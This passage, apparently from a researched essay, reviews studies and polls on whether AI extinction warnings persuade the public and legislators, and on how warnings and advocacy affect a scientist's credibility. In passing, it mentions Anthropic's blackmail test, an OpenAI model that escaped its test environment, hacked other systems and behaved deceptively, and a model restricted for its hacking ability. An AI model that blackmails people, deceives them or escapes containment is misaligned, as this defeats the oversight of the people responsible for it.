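Briefings are only one possible reason that more officials discuss the danger. Legislators sometimes say what prompted them, which allows a rough comparison of the causes. Dunn cited Anthropic's blackmail test. At the April roundtable, many members worried about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it could hack into computer systems. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that news of the model had stirred Congress after a long lull. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which its model had gone rogue. The Senate negotiators were reacting to Coxon. Representative Bill Foster, who supports a select committee on AI, said that AI was often the first thing his voters raised. Of these examples, only Tokuda's remark was prompted directly by an advocate.

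This comparison probably undercounts advocates, since politicians would rather cite events and constituents than lobbyists. Briefings might also have prepared members to see an incident as a sign of something larger. But Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted Sanders to announce his ban, because he announced it before Coxon resigned. Nor can Anthropic's restriction of Mythos have prompted the June 2025 hearing, which took place ten months earlier.

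In the survey of local officials, support for regulation jumped in a single year, although presumably few campaigners on extinction had visited them. ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed seem to have been enough to raise support. But some of that coverage was about extinction, because CAIS published its statement while the 2023 survey was running. Hatz and colleagues don't claim to know which influence mattered most.

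More alarming news doesn't automatically make the extinction warning easier to believe. CeSIA's head found that Mythos helped when discussing cyberattacks with European ministers' advisers, but "people stopped there". Some asked whether it was all hype, and they remained suspicious of Anthropic. CeSIA's head had to agree that the company was good at marketing before insisting that the trend was real. Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's estimate for either a blunder or fear-based advertising ahead of a stock market launch that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Americans had also soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers well before the extinction debate reached them. Members who respond to that mood may welcome a visitor who wants to restrain AI companies, but be more concerned about electricity prices than superintelligence.

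## Experiments on AI warnings

Members of Congress hear about AI from voters, visitors and the news, so their statements can't show what a warning does by itself. Experiments can isolate a warning's effect because researchers randomly assign who reads which message. But the participants in experiments on AI warnings are members of the public, mostly online survey takers, and most of the studies measure how concerned or motivated people feel, not what they think of the speaker. Often participants see only a headline or a sentence, with no speaker. The results are therefore better evidence about belief and action than about credibility.

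### Extinction headlines and present harms

Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions", a claim that researchers can test, at least on the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

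Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. Not every experiment included every rating.

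The table gives the effects of reading the extinction headlines:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
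| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

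A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 on the 1-to-5 scale is about 7% of the range. On the 1-to-10 scale, the increase was about 3% of the range, and chance could easily explain it.

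Only one row supports the complaint about distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold. The third, larger experiment found no such effect. In the first, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

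The measure of capability is somewhat unclear. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this mixed likelihood with impact. A participant could think AI might one day be able to cause extinction without expecting it to do so. A staffer may likewise find a visitor's scenario possible but unlikely.

Foushee's complaint was about what Congress should prioritize, and an experiment on individuals can't answer it. Even if a person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, a committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has none left for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar point. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what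 happens to funding and regulators' attention.

### When messages compete

Raising concern a little may not be enough for a campaign that wants people to write to their representatives, so *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about extinction with messages about other subjects. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

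A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18).

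A message's score rises when respondents choose it as the most compelling and falls when they choose it as the least compelling, so a score near zero means the two roughly balance. The jobs message scored highest, and the message about children also scored very well. The message about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and the one about existential risk scored lowest.

The abstract's claim that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics" overstates the results. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Many of the junior staffers who meet visitors in Washington aren't much older than that, but they are far more interested in policy than most people their age, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would respond.

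The method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. But some theme has to come last, even if every message would have moved people to act. A low score shows that people found extinction less compelling than jobs, but it can't show that the message put anyone off. People also may not act on a message they find compelling. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

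Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but a better message about extinction might still have ranked a place or two higher.

### Why extinction might fail to motivate

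Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing views, so they may reject the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Someone who expects steady progress will find it hard to believe that AI could go from useful to uncontrollable in a few years, and even well-educated people who know about the bias make this mistake. The third is the self-reference effect. People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

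The message test doesn't show which of these barriers, if any, was at work. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than messages about existential risk, which counts against the first explanation. Familiarity could explain the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

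If the main problem is that extinction seems remote, a more personal story might help. Participants in the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* read several stories about AI risks. The most compelling was a hypothetical story, set in the future, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others came from news reports. But the nerve agent story is about one person's death, not human extinction, and a listener could be moved by it without learning anything about loss of control.

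Trippenbach and colleagues go much further, suggesting that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. In November 2025, they pointed to how rarely people searched online for "AI extinction". Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's warning drew 142 million views. People were evidently able to pay attention, though the views don't mean that anyone acted.

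Seismic had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. AI itself ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. 42% said AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% said they did.

Accounts conflict on whether public fear of losing control of AI is growing or shrinking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder, cites Seismic for a fall in public concern from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at Seismic, list the same survey among polls that show concern holding steady at around 60%. The survey was carried out in a single month, so it can't show a two-year trend unless someone compares it with an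 earlier poll, which may have asked a different question. The Seismic staff's account is safer to rely on, and it gives no sign that warnings have halved public concern.

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people accept the extinction warning once somebody has explained it. Experiments that use only a headline or a one-line message can't test this, because they leave out the argument. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as whether training on human writing might make AI systems better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

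Before and after the event, people answered an anonymous poll about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended and 89 completed both polls. Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it could only move from one midpoint to another. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change.

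The change depended on how much people had previously heard about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

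This is roughly what we would expect if inferential distance matters. People who don't know the steps of the argument have the most to gain from an explanation, whereas experts have already heard the steps and accepted or rejected them. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people. If experts had the same 22% chance of moving up as the next most familiar group, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten moved up.

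But newcomers might have held their views less firmly. An hour with a persuasive sceptic could have lowered their estimates by 12 points and left the experts just as unmoved. The question about familiarity also appeared only in the poll after the event, so an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have led some people to decide that they had known only "a little".

The newcomers also began with estimates similar to everyone else's. If unfamiliar steps keep people from accepting the conclusion, those who knew least should have started lower. Self-selection could explain why they didn't. People who found the idea absurd were unlikely to attend a talk with that title, and those who came may have accepted the conclusion on trust. The audience's median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

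The test therefore shows how an explanation affects people who are already worried, and a sceptical staffer may react differently. Newcomers to AI policy can need more basic help. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the public had a poor grasp of what AI is and how it works, so the institute's researchers had to develop a good definition before they could test their messages.

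The Harvard study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, or because they had just spent an hour among people who took the danger seriously. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If they all left with their opinions unchanged, the mean rise across both groups was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and his book and reputation benefit from a good result, though he and Kestin point out most of these limits. They didn't ask the audience what it thought of Soares, which they could have learned from two more questions, on his competence and his honesty.

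### More concern, little action

These studies make different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict on whether extinction warnings work. Hoes and Gilardi compared an extinction message with no message, Trippenbach and colleagues compared it with other messages, and Kestin and Soares compared people with their earlier selves.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the pattern in the studies. Of every 100 people, 10 would write to their representative without hearing any message, 14 would after reading about extinction, and 22 would after reading about jobs. In an experiment, the extinction message would look effective compared with no message and weak compared with the jobs message, and both results would be correct. A campaign that can send only one message should choose jobs if all it wants is letters.

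Polls also suggest that people can believe the claim without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. Most of the people who named AI therefore apparently had some other reason.

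*Effective AI Outreach* discusses a similar gap in another survey, where 22% of people thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in daily life. People can expect a catastrophe decades away and still think mostly about immediate concerns such as rent, though the post calls the gap surprising and argues that everyone in the 22% should worry a lot. Wasil found much the same gap among congressional staffers.

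People can also support action without believing the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI as they listened. In the July round, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If legislators respond similarly, an advocate could win support for a bill without convincing anyone about extinction.

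### A different first sentence for the public

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a founder, concludes that advocates should open differently with different audiences. The founder credits ControlAI with winning over more than a hundred British parliamentarians by warning of extinction, and considers such work vital. But the founder thinks the public will organise only around harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damage to children or a data centre's demand for water. Without organised voters, the founder argues, any safeguards that experts draft will arrive late or succumb to lobbying.

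The post's main evidence is a trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

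The post doesn't explain how the lab calculated the index, but a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled the results, which can make small differences look large. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal for funding, the lab had said it would measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The share of readers who signed a petition after each message would be much easier to interpret than the index.

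Even so, extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, so the result probably isn't due only to wording. The results are less consistent about which theme works best. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British one. Environmental harm came first in the British test, but the American test didn't include it.

The founder also points out that PauseAI's biggest protest drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. This isn't a fair comparison, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching in London. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues that protests against a future superintelligence, with hedged demands such as a pause if everyone else pauses, can attract only a limited number of people.

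Legislators might respond better to warnings than the public does. In a briefing, the speaker has 45 minutes and can show a list of eminent signatories, whereas a campaign advertisement lasts a few seconds. Legislators are also responsible for preparing for disasters that most voters rarely think about. And a campaign in Parliament can make progress with a hundred supporters, while a mass movement needs to interest people who don't follow policy.

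However, the difference between the public and legislators could come entirely from what researchers and campaigners measured. Researchers have tested extinction warnings against other messages with the public, and the extinction warnings did worse. ControlAI's sign-ups involve no such comparison, so legislators might also have preferred to hear about jobs.

Using two messages could also hurt the speaker's credibility. A parliamentarian who has heard about extinction in private may wonder why the same group's posters are about water bills. García Martínez fears that advocates will lose trust when they change their message to suit a party, and the same could happen here. The risk is smaller if the group only changes the order, opening with jobs in public and then saying that extinction is its main worry. The founder hopes that people who first get involved because of AI companions for children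 will come to understand the larger problem.

The founder argues that campaigns about narrow harms can lead to regulation of broader ones, in response to the objection that such campaigns produce the wrong laws. The death of the British teenager Molly Russell drew attention to what Instagram was showing children, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that. A law on AI companions might similarly create testing and incident reporting that would help with more dangerous systems. The founder admits that this is the least proven part of the argument.

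In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist thinks the field has neglected the question of who should speak. The specialist proposes copying Climate Outreach, a British charity that finds out what moves different groups and whom they trust, then trains those messengers. For AI, the messengers might be doctors, scientists or religious leaders. One commenter doubted that the general public should come first and suggested starting with policy audiences and professional groups.

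### Trust in the person giving the warning

Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment measuring how much people trust a speaker who has warned of extinction from AI. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from Engagious's focus groups. In July, Engagious gave participants a scripted argument that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

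For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. This appears to be the incident OpenAI disclosed in July. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable" effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

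An incident may well persuade people better than a famous name, but these results don't establish that, because the August participants were different people and their script had changed in other ways too. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as "dehumanizing" instead of arguing that it makes people dumber. In both rounds, Engagious put the warning after a discussion of present problems because it expected this to build credibility. It didn't report a version with the catastrophe first, so we can't tell whether the order helped.

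Surveys give some idea of how much trust different speakers start with. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five trusted nobody. Trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. This result is convenient for the institute, which is itself a non-profit that campaigns on AI, but it fits with the conservatives' doubts about executives.

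Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national sample of American adults to rate scientists on a scale from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, against 3.91 for scientists in general, and 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56. People thus doubted AI scientists' motives or values more than their knowledge, as some British parliamentarians do with technology executives.

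Party explained little of this. On the full set of questions, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general. Republican legislators may therefore not distrust AI researchers much more than Democratic legislators do, at least if legislators resemble the public.

These ratings describe scientists who hadn't just given a warning, so they can't show whether a warning would raise or lower them. AI scientists' lowest score, 2.33, was on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. A researcher who warns that AI could escape human control is agreeing with something many people already suspect, and might seem unusually honest for saying so.

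## Experiments on expert credibility and on officials as listeners

Climate scientists have long argued about a question similar to the one that divides AI briefers. Many fear that people will stop seeing them as reliable if they sound alarmed or call for action. Researchers have tested this by showing members of the public different messages from the same scientist and asking how credible he seems, which is the comparison needed to tell whether a message reduces credibility. Other researchers have run experiments on legislators, but they measured what the legislators did rather than what they thought of the speaker.

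### Dr Wilson's opinions

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts. Jacobs describes the posts in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The plainest reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. The others added the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of two policies, a general call for action, a call to limit emissions from power plants, or a call to build more nuclear power plants.

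Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Neither describing the dangers nor urging people to act did him detectable harm. Kotcher and colleagues suggest that the nuclear post made people suspect Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. Senator Cruz had a similar suspicion about AI companies' motives.

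A small loss could still have gone unnoticed. About 206 people read each post. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a 7-point scale, as in a later experiment with a similar measure, the margin of error for the difference between two posts would be:

1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/206) ≈ 0.23

So the experiment could easily have missed a true loss of 0.2 points.

Wilson also had an easier task than a visitor to Congress. Participants saw him promote an interview but never saw the interview, as one of Kotcher's co-authors points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* They also couldn't ask him hard questions. The researchers made him an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to advocate.

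Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Someone who saw only their reaction to his call for action might have wrongly blamed the call for their doubts. Briefers who get a cold reception after mentioning extinction could make the same mistake.

### The warning and the request

A speaker may also lose credibility because of the policy they propose. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the dangers, while others also read a proposal for either a mild or a controversial law. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about handwashing, and the controversial one was to make everyone get a flu shot each year.

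The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, compared with describing the dangers alone. The scale ran from 1 to 8.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Only one of the eight proposals, the one on flu shots, caused Wilson a statistically significant loss. Three produced significant gains of 0.26 or more, and the other four changes were not significant. Controversy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because participants considered the flu and climate laws almost equally controversial (3.64 and 3.51 out of 5). Beall and colleagues found that participants' beliefs about Wilson's motives explained part of the effects, especially whether he seemed to want to serve the public.

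This matters for AI because briefers usually combine a warning with a request. A staffer who becomes unreceptive after hearing that AI could cause extinction and that Congress should ban superintelligence may be reacting to the proposed ban. ControlAI's first British statement asked for regulation that the governing party had already promised, so it was more like the handwashing signs than the compulsory flu shots. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the same warning would succeed with a more divisive request. Everyone in the flu experiment read about the dangers, so it can't show how much the warning itself reduces a speaker's credibility either.

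Beall and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Rabinovich and others, on what audiences expect from climate scientists. A persuasive message raised trust among people who believed climate scientists try to persuade, and lowered it among people who believed these scientists only inform. If staffers respond similarly, a visitor who says at the start that they have come to argue for a law should lose less credibility than one who offers a neutral explanation of AI and then presents a bill. That fits Soares's advice to state the agenda openly and Leicht's view that experts lost trust by taking sides.

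### A frightened scientist

Soares advises speakers to treat the danger as seriously as they believe it deserves, whereas cautious briefers worry about seeming hysterical. The closest test is *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025), in which 882 American adults read a blog post by a Professor Wilson. He was either "extremely scared" about climate change, confident that society could limit the damage, or unemotional. Half the posts told a story about a heat wave that closed his children's school, and the other half gave statistics on heat waves.

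| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Frightened | Hopeful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's credibility | 5.01 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| Emotional intensity of the post | 4.55 | 3.98 | 3.87 |
| Perceived risk of climate change | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Willingness to act | 4.10 | 3.99 | 4.11 |

These figures allow a direct estimate of what sounding frightened cost Wilson, compared with sounding neutral:

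credibility cost = 4.86 − 5.01 = −0.15

The frightened Wilson seemed slightly more credible, though chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of credibility runs from about −0.35 to 0.05, with negative values meaning a gain, so a loss of even a tenth of a point is unlikely, at least for this speaker and this audience. Readers found the frightened post more intense, but they were no more worried about climate change and no more willing to do anything about it.

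van Eck and van der Meer recommend matching the tone to the content, with emotion for personal stories and neutrality for facts. Their results support only part of this for credibility. With the personal story, the hopeful Wilson scored 5.18 and the neutral one 4.70, a significant difference. With the statistics, his tone made no significant difference. A briefer who mostly presents facts therefore has little reason, on this evidence, to hide their concern.

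The experiment varied how Wilson felt but not his main claim. In every version he described climate change as a danger, which most participants had heard many times. A visitor who warns a staffer about extinction from AI may be making a claim the staffer has never taken seriously, and in the earlier Bayesian example the speaker lost credibility because the staffer's initial belief was low. Wilson's good result is therefore some evidence for Soares's view that a speaker can show alarm safely, but we can learn little from it about how strange a claim can be before it harms the speaker.

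### Protesters and gardeners

Scientists can go well beyond expressing fear, for example by joining a protest. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. Depending on the version, the protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests, and an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, joined it, endorsed it or didn't appear in the article.

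Fraser's involvement had no apparent effect on trust in environmental scientists generally. Dablander and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 38, meaning that their data were 38 times as likely if there was no effect as under their alternative hypothesis. For trust in Fraser himself the factor was only 1.85, which is weak evidence, and he seemed if anything more trustworthy when he joined the protest than when he endorsed it. Participants whose articles didn't mention Fraser couldn't rate him, so the experiment can't show how joining or endorsing a protest affected his credibility compared with keeping quiet.

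His involvement also did not increase donations to environmental groups or opposition to drilling. Party mattered far more than anything he did, with Republicans trusting him least, independents more and Democrats most.

In a Dutch experiment, advocacy made a scientist more credible. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, asked 996 people to read a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version gave only facts. In the other, the professor told readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of the second version rated him higher, particularly for sensitivity and caring about society, but were no more likely to feel called to action.

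Sensitivity and care are not the same as competence and honesty, which are what credibility means for a briefer. Most of these experiments average all four qualities into one score. Suppose a speaker gains 0.6 points on each of three questions about caring, loses 0.3 on each of three about competence, and stays level on three about honesty. The overall score still rises:

(3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3) / 9 = 0.1

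An experiment on AI warnings should report competence and honesty separately, because a staffer who thinks a visitor is well-meaning but confused won't phone them for advice on a bill. It could also measure perceived objectivity, since van Sebille and colleagues cite a study in which advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest.

### Fear, belief and action

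Even if people trust a speaker, the message might make them reject the claim. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by deciding the danger isn't real.

In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their belief in a just world (the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). The students then read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming (the association's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*).

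The second experiment had only 45 participants. They unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to strengthen their belief in a just world, or "Often, justice will not prevail", to weaken it, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. With about 22 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large effect, of more than 0.8 standard deviations. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it.

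Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. With two colleagues, they called the original studies underpowered and noted that public opinion on climate change had since shifted (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, 2021). They proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total. They also summarised the original result more narrowly than the slogan that fear backfires. Among people who strongly believed in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism when it offered no solution but reduced it when it offered one.

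If that holds for AI, a briefer can keep the frightening claim as long as they also propose something that would help. ControlAI's briefings end with a specific request, so they would count as dire but solvable. Clark's imaginary visitor tells the policymaker that painful measures would only buy time, a message much closer to the version that backfired. But the original studies are too small to justify redesigning a briefing, and they measured belief in climate change, not opinions of the speaker.

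Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a far larger test, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, including provoking negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

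The negative-emotion message increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned, and it reduced support for climate policies among people sceptical about climate change. Whether frightening people seems advisable therefore depends on which outcome researchers measure.

Tiredness or lack of time may partly explain the result for trees, since Vlasceanu and colleagues noticed that the approaches that reduced tree planting also took participants the longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time taken, some approaches still reduced tree planting, but five others now increased it.

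The split between sharing and planting resembles what briefers report from Washington. A frightening message could encourage a staffer to pass a visitor's leaflet to a colleague, which takes a few seconds, without getting them to draft an amendment, which takes days. But belief in climate change already averaged about 86 on a 100-point scale in the control group, whereas many staffers have no settled view about AI and extinction. Their first reaction to the claim could therefore matter more.

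Politics may also make climate change a poor guide to AI. Most Americans know which party worries about climate change, so they can place a climate scientist politically before reading the scientist's message. In the United States, the parties began with more agreement on AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in three states to examine whether this is changing. Where legislators don't yet have a party line on AI, a speaker's message might affect their opinion of the speaker more than Wilson's posts did, for better or worse.

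### Officials who didn't know they were being tested

Officials can change policy in response to research that outsiders bring them. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) gave Brazilian mayors findings about a cheap policy that had already worked, and the mayors then changed their cities' policies. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville have studied how policymakers revise their beliefs when they see evidence. This research is encouraging for people with a modest, tested proposal, such as a way for companies to report AI incidents. It is less relevant to a warning about extinction, because superintelligence has never existed and there are no past results to show officials.

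Researchers have also randomised what American legislators hear about real bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which state legislators would receive policy research on pending proposals. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study how legislators learn about proposals from staff briefings, cues and group deliberation.

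The closest experiment on AI began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

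Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of control offices had engaged, the rates would have been 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with stories, a gap too small to show that stories work better. The stories were about familiar kinds of harm or rivalry. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another about competition between the United States and China. Ethics and competition attracted equal interest, regardless of party.

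None of this measures credibility, because an office decides whether to click before it knows much about the sender. A click is closer to accepting a meeting than to trusting the visitor afterwards. But it is a better sign of interest than a staffer's behaviour in a meeting, because staffers may act interested to be polite and have no such reason to click on a link.

Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy and in legislatures with more staff and resources. The first result suggests that the curiosity Wasil met among newcomers in 2023 was not limited to Washington and may fade as legislators learn more. The second suggests that offices with few staff, which most need outside help, may be the least able to use it. Someone who approaches a part-time legislature might get no reply for reasons unrelated to the message.

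### The trial that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned legislators or their staff to hear either an extinction warning or a milder message about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. The first, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, was about the difficulty of aligning AI. The second, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The third, by Bill Joy, was an older warning that focused on other technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

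This is a useful model because the WIRED article provides a milder message about AI to compare with the warnings. But each passage had a different author, so a version for staffers would need to attribute all of them to one person.

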